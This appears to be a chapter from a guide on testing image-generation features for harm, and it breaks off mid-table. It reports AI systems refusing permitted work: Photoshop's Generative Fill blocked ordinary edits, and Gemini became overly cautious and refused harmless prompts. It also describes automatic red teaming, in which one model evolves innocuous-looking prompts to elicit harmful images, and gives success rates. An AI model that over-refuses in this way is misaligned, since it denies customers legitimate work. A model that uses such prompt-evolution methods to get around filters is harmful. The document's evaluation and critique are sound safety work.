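*ART* (2024), short for automatic red teaming, uses a loop of AI models instead of the public. One language model, the Writer, composes a prompt, and the image model under test makes a picture from it. A second model, the Guide, looks at the picture and suggests changes to the prompt to bring the next picture closer to a chosen kind of harm. The researchers trained the Writer and the Guide on harmless-looking prompts and harmful pictures from Lexica, a public gallery of AI images. After 50 rounds, four text detectors check the prompts and a panel of image detectors checks the pictures.

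A prompt counted as a success if it passed the text detectors and at least one of five pictures made from it set off an image detector. On average, 56% of the prompts succeeded against Stable Diffusion 1.5, 58% against version 2.1 and 63% against the larger XL model. None of the three had its usual outside filters. The researchers also reported successes against DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, which did have filters, but only as case studies.

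For comparison, the researchers also tested captions of everyday photos from a standard research collection. This test is more useful to a feature team because the captions are much closer to what customers type. Of the 248 captions that passed the text detectors, 16 (6.45%) produced a flagged picture. The researchers attributed this mainly to oversensitive detectors, so a team that got the same result would have to look at the 16 sets of pictures before deciding whether to worry.

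How much the choice of judge matters became clearer in 2026. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, ran ART and a newer tool of their own against later models. They had three AI systems judge the results, and three trained people judged a sample of 220 pairs for each tool and model. These are the success rates of the newer tool against a version of Stable Diffusion with extra safety training and against FLUX.1-schnell, a model without it:

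| Who judged the image harmful | Safety-trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FLUX.1-schnell |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, a general model from Google | 32.5% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA Guard, a safety model | 23.6% | 49.6% |
| Google SafeSearch, a commercial filter | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| At least one of three people | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| At least two of three people | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| All three people | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The human judges applied a stricter test in one respect, because they also had to find the prompt harmless. Even so, the success rate against FLUX was 1%, 11% or 59% depending on the judge. Gemma 3 and LLaVA Guard also rated the safety-trained model about half as risky as FLUX, whereas the majority of human judges saw no improvement. The gap between 15% and 11% is small enough to be chance. A team that chose its model on the automatic scores alone might pay for safety training that makes no noticeable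 difference to its customers.

ART still worked on newer systems. Ma and colleagues tested it against a commercial Stable Diffusion service with its own moderation and measured a success rate of 40% with Gemma 3 as the judge and 0.6% with SafeSearch. It is sensible to use such tools to identify where a feature might fail and have people confirm the failures.

### Photo editors, video and combined images

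Much of the recent evidence on image models concerns people who ask for harmful content. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested five open models, and human raters found that 89% of prompts for gore produced harmful content. Some commercial editors are stricter. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana would not turn safe images into explicitly harmful ones. We can learn little from either result about harmful content that users didn't ask for.

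*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tests something closer to a customer's request. It pairs 660 photos, half of them safe and half unsafe, with nine general editing instructions and records whether each editor allows the edit. The editors' decisions depended largely on the words and little on the photo. An input filter that checks only the prompt has the same fault. However, the test uses the clearest examples of safe and unsafe photos, so it leaves out borderline pictures and ordinary portraits that become harmful when edited.

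*SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests video models that animate a starting image according to a text instruction. The image and the text may each look harmless but be harmful together. For example, a photo of a politician and a description of a scene can produce a video of a fabricated event. The benchmark's test cases are meant to break a rule, so they too show what a model can be led to do, but not how often customers will encounter such output by chance.

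Images that are harmless on their own can also become harmful when someone puts them side by side, as in a storyboard or a set of slides. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) measured how well software detects these combinations. OpenAI's moderation service caught 16% of the harmful ones, and services from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent caught between 10% and 30%. General-purpose models did better, and the best of those tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 71% but wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless combinations. Newer models may do better, but a team that checks one picture at a time shouldn't expect to catch harmful combinations.

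Long editing sessions have a similar weakness. Suppose a portrait starts with a harm score of 0.10, each edit adds 0.06, and the filter flags an edit only if it raises the previous version's score by more than 0.10. After five edits the score is 0.40, but the filter has flagged nothing. If the filter compared each result with the original upload instead, it would flag the second edit, when the total rise reaches 0.12.

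None of these 2026 tests starts from everyday requests by customers of a current commercial editor, so they don't show how often today's products cause harm by accident. A team has to find that out for its own feature.

### A test set for one feature

For the photo editor's "Replace background" button, a reasonable test set might look like this, though the sizes are only illustrative:

| Part of the set | Size | What the team learns |
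|---|---|---|
| Random sample of expected use | 3,000 requests | How often customers will meet harm |
| Legitimate but sensitive subjects, such as swimwear, hospitals and religious dress | 1,200 requests | Which kinds of request go wrong |
| Matched photos of people who differ in one respect, such as gender or skin color | 400 pairs | Whether the feature treats one group worse |
| Requests by local speakers, in their own words | 1,000 requests | What fails outside English and the company's home culture |
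| Sessions of five edits in a row | 300 sessions | Whether small changes add up |

The first part is the hardest to collect, because an unreleased feature has no customers. Requests from trial users are the best source, if those users agree. Failing that, the team could use customers' searches of the editor's stock background library, which show what they want behind their portraits. Prompts the team invents will probably be too tidy.

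Each part needs its own result. Suppose 90% of real requests use wide portraits, 9% use tight crops and 1% show people in swimwear, and that harm occurs in 0.1%, 2% and 10% of them. The rate that customers will experience is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.37%.

If the team tests 1,000 of each and pools the results, it will get about 4%, which is eleven times too high. The estimate could just as easily be too low if the set contained too few crops.

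The matched photos let the team check whether the edit treats women and men differently. Suppose the edit exposes only one person in 14 of the 400 pairs, and in 12 of those it is the woman. If gender made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The team should treat this difference as a fault even if the overall rate is within its limit.

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Nibbler, provides good evidence for testing with local people. It repeated the task with more than 500 students in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, who submitted 26,139 pairs. Stereotyping was the most common harm and sexual images were relatively rare, roughly the reverse of Nibbler's results. Nigerian students reported more hate and harassment than the others, and Indian students reported more harms involving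 religion.

Some of the students' complaints fit no standard category. They objected to pictures that broke religious rules, showed locally illegal acts or contained bad omens. Other pictures were wrong in ways that an outsider might miss. A request for one Indian festival produced scenes from another, and a request for a surgeon from Ghana's Ewe people produced a white man operating on a sheep. A customer designing a greeting card could unknowingly publish a picture of the wrong festival. The image models were old and university students don't represent a whole region, so the rates may not carry over, though the kinds of mistake probably do.

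The students often mixed English with a local language. ShieldGemma, a safety filter from Google, passed 39% of the mixed-language prompts that it flagged in their English versions. Perspective, another text filter, changed its verdict in both directions, treating the mixed version more leniently for 5.3% of prompts and more harshly for 5.0%. A team therefore has to measure both missed harm and over-blocking in each language its customers use.

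The tests should run on the complete feature and generate as many pictures per request as the customer will see. If each picture has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and the feature shows three, the chance per request is nearly 0.3%. It also helps to keep half of the test requests from whoever tunes the filters. Otherwise they may correct the results for those particular requests and leave the underlying fault in place.

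### When raters disagree

Raters should include people from the groups depicted, but a few people can't represent their whole group's views. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people re-rate 1,000 Nibbler pairs. The raters came from 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers chose pairs that had divided earlier raters, so agreement on ordinary test images should be higher.

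Women tended to find the images more harmful to themselves than men did. A randomly chosen woman would give a higher score than a randomly chosen man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The figure for Black raters compared with white raters was 0.57. These gaps are real but modest, so much of the disagreement must be between people in the same group. The exception was Black raters under 44, who agreed with each other clearly more than they agreed with everyone else. Averaging over all raters would dilute their shared view.

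Majority voting hides objections like these, but letting any one rater veto a picture would reject too many harmless ones. If 25 raters each wrongly flag 2% of harmless pictures, at least one of them will object to about 40% of those pictures. A better rule is to have someone who knows the subject review every objection, and to let the severity of the harm decide how much agreement the team needs. One credible objection to a possible intimate image should be enough to stop the release, while for a clumsy costume the team can record the split and ask the raters for their reasons.

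### Protecting the testers

Red-teaming can hurt the people who do it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red-teamers, unlike content moderators, have to invent harmful material as well as look at it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that moderators who review child sexual abuse material can develop symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress, and that research on red-teamers' mental health is limited. The people best placed to recognize demeaning pictures of their own group may also find them the most painful to see. When the organizers of *Going PLACES* paid for a counselor in Punjab, about 39% of the students there used the service.

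Some protections for raters are easy to add. Nibbler's raters saw blurred images until they chose to clear them, and the raters in *Whose View of Safety?* saw only the prompt until they decided to view or skip the picture. A feature team can do the same, and it should pay raters for the pictures they skip. It can also have software remove the most obviously harmful images first, so that raters see fewer of them. Raters still need to check a random sample of what the software passed, because even the better filters missed about one harmful image in seven in the Nibbler data.

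## Adobe Firefly's tests and blocked words

Firefly is Adobe's family of image models. Adobe opened it as a limited beta in March 2023, on a separate website where people could make pictures and decorated lettering from text. On May 23, Adobe (2023) announced Generative Fill, which put Firefly into Photoshop to extend photos and add or remove objects. Nearly all public information about Firefly's safety work comes from Adobe, though customers and a few outside researchers have since learned how some of it performed in practice.

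### What Adobe tested

At launch, Adobe published a six-part rubric that its designers used to judge Firefly's output. Four parts covered quality, such as resolution, anatomy and how closely a picture matched its prompt. The other two covered sexualized, violent, hateful or stereotyped content, and the variety of skin tones, ages, genders, body types and cultures in the results. Timothy Bardlavens, Adobe's director of product equity, said that removing all potential for harm was impossible and that the goal was to do better.

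A fuller account followed in Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI*. The Product Equity team, which works on making Adobe's tools more equitable, ran the effort with the Ethical Innovation, Trust & Safety, Legal and Firefly teams. They tested prompts for four circumstances:

- The wording of a prompt unexpectedly leads to a harmful picture.
- Someone deliberately tries to get around the safeguards.
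- The model produces harmful content, which the teams assessed by type, frequency and severity to decide what to fix first.
- The model exaggerates a stereotype.

The list covers both misuse and harm that users didn't prompt. It leaves out harmless requests that the filters block, although Adobe warns in the same article against stifling creative expression. This omission may help explain what happened later in Photoshop.

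Adobe reports that its teams assessed over 25,000 prompts, 50,000 images and 3,700 pieces of feedback. These totals show substantial effort, but Adobe doesn't report how many of the images were harmful, how the prompts were divided among the four circumstances, or how much of the testing came before the beta opened. Some of it probably came later, because the article also describes complaints on social media and improvements over several months. The rule of three doesn't help either, because Adobe wrote many of its prompts to provoke bad outputs.

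### Dropping a word or blocking the prompt

The teams used red teaming to find words that could produce harmful images, starting with racial slurs and words that sexualize children. Firefly checks each prompt before it makes an image.

One way Firefly handles a blocked word is to drop it and generate images from the rest of the prompt. Adobe's example is "Vanna White dancing". Because White, an American game-show host, is famous, Firefly removes her name and works from "a woman dancing". The customer gets four pictures of a dancer and a message that Firefly has removed one or more words. Adobe explains on Firefly's help page that the models depict public figures only if Adobe Stock, the company's picture library, offers them for commercial use.

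The other response is to block the whole request. The customer gets no pictures, only a request to try a different prompt and a button to flag the decision for review.

Dropping the name works well for White, because the user still gets a usable picture without a fake of her. It doesn't protect a person in an uploaded photo, since the user can edit that photo without typing a name.

Dropping a word is riskier when the word is central to the request. If the software deletes "handicapped" from "a handicapped athlete", the customer gets an athlete with no visible disability, and the result looks like a normal answer. Blocking the whole request would at least make the failure obvious. Blocking is also better when a request sexualizes a child, because the prompt may still describe the child after a word is dropped. Adobe doesn't explain in the article how it decides whether to drop a word or block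 the request.

Customers' main complaint was that Firefly didn't tell them which word had caused the problem. In a forum thread that opened in the first week of the beta, *Show words omitted from prompt or violates content guidelines* (2023), people posted their prompts and guessed at the word. One had asked for a cat in sunglasses driving a car, pursued by cyborgs. An Adobe employee replied that the company might revisit its decision not to show the words, and the thread is still labelled "Open for Voting". A plausible reason for the decision is that naming the word helps abusers find a substitute. That is a good reason to be vague about slurs and child abuse, but a poor one for most other words.

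### Starting strict and loosening later

Adobe calls its approach "safeguard then scale". A team starts with long lists of blocked words and shortens them as its classifiers, the software that sorts harmful content from harmless, get better at taking context into account. The argument for starting with long lists is that a customer can rephrase a refused prompt, but nobody can take back a harmful picture once it has spread.

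Blocking words affects some groups more than others, though. Words for minority groups often appear in abuse, so they are likely to be blocked even when people use them to describe themselves. Adobe learned from social media that Firefly wasn't consistently producing pictures for "drag queen", so a safeguard meant to prevent demeaning pictures of a group risked excluding the group altogether. Adobe then wrote a set of test prompts about gender identity and used it to train the model. Adobe says the pictures of drag queens became less stereotyped and more varied in race, body type and age.

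The fix was sensible, but the evidence that it worked is thin, because Adobe gives no results for prompts that it held back from training. Customers also kept complaining about other words. In June 2023, one reported in the forum thread that "lesbians on a date in space" triggered a safety message but "two women on a date in space" did not. Another said that Firefly rejected "zombie" but accepted ghosts and demons. Adobe's own article gives "zombie" as one example of a word that a team should take care not to censor.

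A company that plans to start with strict rules needs a quick way to loosen them. Adobe's customers had to wait even after the company decided to allow a word. On May 16, 2023, an employee wrote that "handicapped" should never have been on the list, blamed an internal miscommunication and said the company had removed it. The change reached customers about a week later, and by then one of them was complaining of a three-week wait. The same employee said that Adobe had taken "ominous" off the list a few weeks earlier but that the change was still not live.

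A team could also find many wrongly blocked words before launch by collecting, say, 300 words that people use for their own identity, religion or disability and putting each into ten harmless sentences. It could run those 3,000 prompts through the input filter without generating pictures or using raters, and any refusal would probably be a mistake. Firefly machine-translates prompts from over 100 languages into English, so the team should also test the translations, in case a harmless word is translated into a blocked one.

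### Adjusting who appears in a picture

If a customer types only "woman", the prompt leaves her age, skin tone and everything else to the model. Adobe says it set a distribution of race and skin tone for each region so that a general prompt returns people representative of that region. *Harm and Bias Evaluation and Solution for Adobe Firefly*, a presentation by an Adobe engineering manager (Li, 2024), describes increasing variety while the system processes the prompt and using different strategies for different regions.

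Matching a region's population can conflict with another of Adobe's goals, what Adobe calls discoverable representation, which means that people can see diversity within a reasonable share of the results. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a region and Firefly shows four pictures per prompt. The chance that none of the four shows a member of that group is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Someone from the group could run the prompt several times and reasonably conclude that the tool leaves them out, even though the distribution is exactly as intended. The user's region may also be irrelevant to the project, as when a designer in Berlin makes a leaflet for a clinic in Accra.

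Two independent studies show who appeared in Firefly's images. In one, *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked four image generators in 2024 for photos of patients with each of 29 diseases. Firefly refused the requests for HIV infection and liver cirrhosis, and produced 80 pictures for each of the other diseases.

| Source of the pictures | Men | White people |
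|---|---|---|
| Firefly | 49% | 87% |
| Bing Image Generator | 55% | 68% |
| Meta Imagine | 48% | 28% |
| Midjourney | 42% | 78% |
| Real patients, for comparison | 52% | 20% |

Firefly's pictures had the largest share of White patients, at 87%. Most of the researchers worked in Munich, and if they sent the prompts from there, Adobe's regional adjustment might explain some of this. A share that high would still be wrong for malaria and sickle cell anemia, which mostly affect people in or from Africa. Firefly also drew women with prostate cancer and men with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Wiegand and colleagues suspect that a correction for gender bias produced these pictures. Of the 14 diseases that mainly affect one age group, sex or ethnic group, Firefly got the basic pattern right for two and Midjourney for nine.

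The second study, *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (Gandhi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), found almost the reverse on race. Gandhi and colleagues collected 250 Firefly pictures of eye doctors "in North America" in September 2024. The doctors were 54% men, 27% Asian and 16% Black, while real ophthalmologists in the United States are 73% men, 21% Asian and 3% Black. The doctors in pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 were 79% men and 93% White. Gandhi and colleagues point out that whether a picture should match the profession as it is or show a wider range of people depends on how the picture will be used. For example, Firefly's eye doctors would suit a recruitment poster better than a report on the current workforce.

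In both studies, Firefly depicted nearly equal numbers of men and women whatever the subject, while the racial mix changed enormously. This is consistent with a general push toward gender balance that depends little on the prompt's subject. Reports in 2024 also described Firefly producing historically inaccurate pictures of people, a problem better known from Google Gemini. Neither study can show whether Adobe's work reduced bias, because neither compares Firefly before and after a change.

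### Two ways to complain

Firefly users rate a picture's quality with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and report harm with a separate "Report" button. The button opens a form with eight reasons, including "biased", "offensive" and "nudity/sexual content", and a box for comments. Separating the two is a good idea, because a report of a racist picture would otherwise get lost among complaints about ugly hands. Adobe also warns that people will report less harm if the control for reporting it is hard to find.

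None of the eight reasons covers a word that Firefly wrongly removed. The screen that appears when Firefly blocks a whole prompt has a review button, but a customer whose prompt lost one word still gets pictures and never sees that screen. In the forum thread, an Adobe employee told such customers to press thumbs-down and explain. This mixes their complaints with complaints about quality, so Adobe would have to read the comments to count how many are about over-blocking.

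### How Adobe reviews a feature

In a 2024 brief for business customers, Adobe's *Generative AI Built for Business*, the company sets out eight phases for a new AI feature:

1. The product team fills in an ethics assessment, and Adobe's AI Ethics Review Board decides whether the risk is low or high.
2. The team assembles the training data, which for Adobe's own models comes from Adobe Stock, licensed work and material out of copyright.
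3. It trains the model and adds data where the output falls short.
4. It builds the model into an application.
5. Adobe tests for the same four circumstances as in 2023, and its security staff attack the feature.
6. The board may carry out a final review.
7. The feature usually goes to a private group of business customers, then to a public beta, then to everyone.
8. Adobe collects feedback and makes changes.

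A low-risk feature goes ahead after the first phase. If a feature is high-risk, the ethics team works with its developers until it meets Adobe's principles. This lets a small team concentrate on the features that need it. But the risk rating depends on the product team's own answers on a form, and Nahar and colleagues watched developers elsewhere ignore such forms or fill them in afterwards. Someone independent should recheck a sample of the features rated low-risk.

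The documents don't make clear whether the final review is compulsory. The brief and Adobe's *Building responsible generative AI solutions for the new creative era* (2024) both say the board "may" conduct one. Li describes a committee that examines the evaluation before launch, followed by a "go/no-go decision". Perhaps only high-risk features go through this review. None of the three documents gives a threshold that would force a "no", such as a maximum rate of unwanted nudity. They also date from the year after Firefly's launch, so they don't prove that the first version went through the same phases.

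### Ordinary edits that Photoshop refused

The first complaint about Generative Fill in the forum thread *Generated images violate user guidelines* (2023) appeared on the day the feature launched. A customer wanted to extend a picture of a woman in a bunny costume. Photoshop completed one ear but refused to continue the legs, which were in stockings. The thread grew to about 1,380 replies. People reported refusals when they retouched a birthmark, finished a cat's paw, extended an office floor or removed a cigarette from a woman's hand in a wedding photo. Several said the word "elk" failed, and one of them found that "moose" worked.

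Adobe added a button for requesting a review to the Photoshop beta in late August. On November 7, 2023, 24 weeks after the launch, it updated the service and told customers to expect fewer errors when editing on or near skin. In *Updates to issues encountered while generating images (User Guidelines Violations)*, Pete.Green (2023), a community manager at Adobe, wrote that the company had made the filters less sensitive and was still looking for the right balance. Customers were still complaining in that thread in 2025. One said in March that they had reported 165 blocked images, and another wrote in May that Photoshop refused a fully clothed model.

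Firefly blocked more than Adobe's written rules prohibited. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) compared the published rules of five companies. OpenAI and Midjourney specifically restricted non-explicit nudity as well, while Adobe's rules mentioned only explicit nudity. Adobe's May 2026 guidelines still ban "pornographic material or explicit nudity". A customer could therefore follow the rules and still get a warning about violating them.

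Nobody outside Adobe knows how common these refusals were. One customer estimated in August 2023 that Photoshop wrongly blocked 15 to 25% of their attempts to extend a picture, but that was a guess, posted in a thread that attracted people with the problem. The review button gives Adobe more cases, but Adobe can't calculate a rate from them because many people give up without pressing it. To get a rate, Adobe would have to examine a random sample of refused edits from customers who had agreed to share them.

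Most of the customers in the thread were using a beta version of Photoshop, as volunteers on the forum repeatedly pointed out. A beta is a reasonable place to discover that a filter is too strict, since customers have other ways to edit their photos. Discovering missed nudity that way is worse, because the person in the photo never joined the beta. Adobe's decision to err toward refusal on the first day is therefore defensible, but it is harder to defend a filter that clothed people were still setting off two years later.

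Testing may have contributed to the problem. Li's presentation includes a case study on the likelihood of nudity in Generative Fill. A team that tracks only this likelihood can lower it by refusing every picture that shows a lot of skin, so the team also needs a limit on refusals of ordinary photos, like the one suggested for the portrait button.

Adobe's filters were also stricter in some features than in others. One artist reported that Firefly's website rejected a prompt for a dreary, nightmarish model of a bank, but that Photoshop would extend such a picture with equally dark material. When a customer extended a picture without a prompt, Adobe could only judge the picture itself, and its filters were apparently stricter about bare skin than about dark imagery.

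### What would show fewer harms

No figure in these documents shows that Firefly did less harm after Adobe's work than before. The closest result is Li's comparison of two image models by the skin color, gender and age of the people in their images. The presentation labels them only "Image Model A" and "Image Model B", so customers can't tell whether either is the version they use. Adobe also displays large grids of varied faces, couples and hairstyles as signs of progress, but a company chooses which pictures go into such a grid, and the article includes no matching grid from the earlier version. On its current page about responsible AI, Adobe says that developers should measure and document harm when it occurs, but gives no measurements there.

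Adobe could make a convincing comparison without much difficulty. It could run the same 1,000 held-back prompts through the old and new versions, shuffle the pictures, and have raters from the groups concerned judge them without knowing which version made which. It would be enough at first to report, for each version, the share of pictures that the raters found harmful and the share of harmless prompts that the filters refused. If Adobe published only the first figure, readers couldn't tell whether the new version was safer or just refused more.

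### Other companies' models inside Firefly

In 2025 Adobe began offering other companies' models alongside its own in Firefly. By November 2026 it listed models from eleven outside companies across its products, including Google, OpenAI, Runway, ElevenLabs and ByteDance. Adobe says its criteria for choosing these models include demand, feasibility and quality. It doesn't name safety, though that may also be a criterion.

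Adobe doesn't review partner models the same way as its own. In the 2024 brief, Adobe said that every AI feature goes through its ethics process, whoever made the model, and that it may add filters around an outside model. But in a fact sheet on partner models, Adobe (2026) assigns testing for harm and bias to the model's provider and adds that "Adobe does not validate the partner's attestations." In the equivalent document for Firefly's own models, Adobe (2025) says that its own teams do this testing.

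The statements don't strictly contradict each other. Adobe could review the feature, including its menus, warnings and reporting tools, and take the provider's word about the model. But many of the safeguards Adobe describes for Firefly, such as the selected training data and the work on "drag queen", are part of its own models and don't carry over to Google's. The fact sheet describes a prompt's path from Photoshop through an Adobe gateway to the partner and back without mentioning a content filter. This is weak evidence that there is none, because Adobe's description of its own models also leaves out their filters.

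Switching models can also change what the software refuses. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of wrongly refused prompts, includes FLUX1.1 Pro, a model from Black Forest Labs that Adobe now offers. The model checks finished pictures for sexual and similarly sensitive content, which stops more of the harmful requests in those categories but also more of the harmless ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused almost nothing, harmful or harmless. A photographer who switches models to avoid false warnings may therefore also lose protection against harmful content, though *OVERT* didn't test any model through Adobe's products, where the settings may differ.

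Adobe's marketing blurs these differences. On a page about partner models, Adobe tells customers that all their work "remains safe, protected". Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* questioned how Adobe's promise fits with models whose makers may not have licensed their training data. That dispute is about copyright, and "commercially safe" has never meant that a model won't make a fake nude of someone or draw a stereotype, though a customer could easily read it that way.

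Adobe could test each outside model on the same prompts and photos it uses for Firefly, and publish the results beside the model's name. These tests wouldn't require access to the model's internals or training data. The provider's own tests can't replace them because they don't cover Adobe's finished feature.

The choice of model also affects how Adobe can fix problems after release. In May 2026, a customer complained about a racist slur in a picture made by Firefly (jima58052571, 2026, *Why would Firefly add a derogeory word/ethic slur to my image*). The customer had asked for a collage about tax and property that included a diverse group of people looking at a house. Adobe apologized and promised to pass the report on. Because the prompt was harmless, only a check of the lettering in the finished picture could have stopped the slur. To fix the cause, Adobe must first identify the model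 that made the picture, which it can do from the Content Credentials, the record of origin it attaches to generated images. Adobe can retrain its own models, but with a partner's model it can only filter the output, stop offering the model or ask the partner to repair it.

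## Google Gemini's pictures of people and a bias fix that failed

If a customer asks for "a doctor" without describing the person, the image model has to supply a gender, an age and a skin color. Google's Imagen 2 produced a narrow range of people. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on the next version, compares the two models on 140 professions, with 100 pictures of each. In Imagen 2's pictures, 71% of the people had one of the three lightest skin tones on a ten-step scale, and none had either of the two darkest. Only 30% looked like women, and 94% of those women looked under 35, compared with 64% of the men.

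Many customers who use a feature built on such a model don't see people like themselves in the pictures they generate. The Stable Diffusion users interviewed by Ghosh and colleagues complained about this. To avoid this problem, Google adjusted its chatbot's image feature to show a wider range of people. The adjustment caused a new harm, and Google had to switch off pictures of people three weeks after launch.

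### Three weeks in February 2024

Google added image generation to Bard, the chatbot it soon renamed Gemini, on February 1, 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The feature was free and worked in English in most countries at launch. Google's launch announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, listed its safeguards: a watermark, limits on violent and sexual content, and filters against pictures of named people. It didn't mention any check on whether the people in a picture suited the request.

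*Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that critics soon found pictures of Black Founding Fathers of the United States and complained that Gemini refused to depict white people. Gemini also drew Black soldiers in the army of Nazi Germany. These pictures were inaccurate, and they also showed people whom the Nazis persecuted as the perpetrators. The harm was unprompted, because nobody had asked Gemini to do this.

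Google paused pictures of people on February 22, as reported by Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. The next day a Google senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, named two faults:

- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning didn't account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.
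- Over time, the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it misread as sensitive.

Raghavan said that a user who asks Gemini for football players may want a range of people, but one who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get a picture of that person. He said the same about requests for people in a particular culture or period.

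Raghavan also pointed out that the Gemini feature was separate from Imagen 2, the model it was built on. If the fault lay in what Google had added, testing Imagen 2 alone would have missed it. The second fault developed over time, so it would have been hard to catch with any single test. Catching a fault like this requires a team to repeat its tests of ordinary requests after each change to the feature.

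### Ways to vary who appears

Raghavan called the safeguard "tuning" and didn't say how it worked. Companies have several ways to vary the people in generated pictures, and each can fail when a prompt names a group or a historical period.

The slowest option is to change the model, either by training it on more varied pictures or by rewarding it for variety. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes the second approach. Before the extra training, the open model FLUX.1-dev responded to a request for 16 pictures of a bookkeeper with 12 white and four Latino people, 13 of them women. Afterward, it drew seven white, three Asian, three Latino, two Black and one Indian person, with nine men and seven women. The researchers also ran 80 prompts for things like animals and empty rooms, and found that the training had not made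 the model add people to them. A team would need a similar check with prompts such as "a Viking", because the training could make the model vary the people in those pictures too.

Varied training data doesn't make a model historically accurate, either. In *Synthetic History* (2025), De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić used three open models to generate 30,000 pictures of everyday activities in different periods. The pictures included headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s, and often showed an implausible mix of people for the period. The study judged that mix against a language model's estimates, so its finding about people is less certain than its finding about out-of-period objects.

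A much quicker method is to add words to the customer's prompt before it reaches the model. This also works for a company that rents its model. But if the software adds "from diverse racial groups" to every prompt, it will also add the phrase to a prompt for "the Founding Fathers", and it will make a request for an elderly white man contradictory.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much diversity phrases in prompts reduced historical accuracy, using 756 test cases about participants in real events. One score for race was the share of seven racial groups that a picture correctly included or left out. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 scored 65% without a diversity phrase, and 57% and 56% with two different ones. When a language model first added relevant facts from Wikipedia to the prompt, the score rose to 69%, even with a diversity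 phrase. DALL-E 3's pictures were often historically wrong even without a diversity phrase, although the software that classified the faces may account for some of the errors.

Adding words to a prompt also has unpredictable effects. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested five models using prompts with and without diversity instructions. Google's Imagen 4 drew every chief executive as white without the instructions and none as white with them. The instructions did not change the racial mix of DALL-E 3's athletes. There were only ten pictures for each job and type of prompt, so small differences mean little, but a swing from all to none is unlikely to be chance.

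A better version first checks whether the prompt leaves the person's gender and race open. In *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues had a language model identify which genders and races fitted each subject and add them to the prompt. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, this produced more variety than the unmodified model and fewer people who didn't fit the subject than adding attributes at random. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) sets a target for each request, such as equal shares or the real makeup of a profession, and uses separate prompts to meet it. A reviewer can then compare the pictures with the target and dispute the target itself.

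The third option is to make more pictures than the customer will see and choose a varied set. This can't help much if the model rarely draws anyone outside its default. If 4% of its pictures of "a person" show someone who isn't white, a set of 16 has a 52% chance of showing only white people. In historical scenes, choosing for variety can make errors more visible. Suppose 2% of a model's pictures of a medieval court show someone who couldn't have been there. Four pictures taken at random will include such an error about 8% of the time. If the software makes 16 and picks the four most varied, it will tend to include any picture that differs from the rest, and the customer could see an error about 28% of the time.

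### The same errors at Adobe

In March 2024, Albergotti tried similar prompts on Adobe Firefly, which adjusts the people in its pictures based on the user's region. Firefly also produced Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the Constitutional Convention of 1787. When asked for an old white man as a comic-book character, it drew one, along with a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. A customer had reported almost the same problem in May 2023, nine months before Google's launch.

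Adobe replied that Firefly wasn't meant for photorealistic pictures of real or historical events, and that these images were "inadvertently off base". The first point doesn't cover the comic-book character, who was neither photorealistic nor historical. The Decoder's *Firefly follows Google's footsteps in creating AI images that distort historical reality* added that Meta's image generator was also making historical errors.

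Adobe's training data and company culture were quite different from Google's, yet both products failed in the same way. This suggests a fault in the general method of adding variety without enough attention to context. The shared failure doesn't show which technique either company used, and Albergotti chose prompts that had already made Gemini fail, so his test gives no error rate.

### Misplaced values or too little testing

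Many critics blamed Google's politics. Elon Musk was among those who called the company "woke", and WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* reported claims that Gemini was biased against white people. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that Gemini's errors weren't really accidents and reflected an extreme left-wing view in a company whose culture was out of control.

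*Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes a different explanation from Brin, Google's cofounder. He said that Google had "definitely messed up", mostly by not testing thoroughly, and that people had good reason to be upset. Albergotti saw a technical limit in the models of the time, which had difficulty distinguishing when their designers wanted variety from when they wanted historical accuracy.

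The Firefly results count against any explanation that depends on Google's culture alone. They don't rule out a broader version of the critics' argument, in which both companies worried so much about showing too little variety that they neglected the opposite error. Deciding which errors to look for is partly a question of values. But the testing explanation has stronger support, because the prompts that produced faulty images were easy to think of and users found them within weeks. Testing those prompts would have exposed the problem whatever the designers believed.

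### A test with three correct answers

Such a test needs at least three kinds of prompt, because the correct result differs for each. The limits here are illustrative.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Correct result | The release stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
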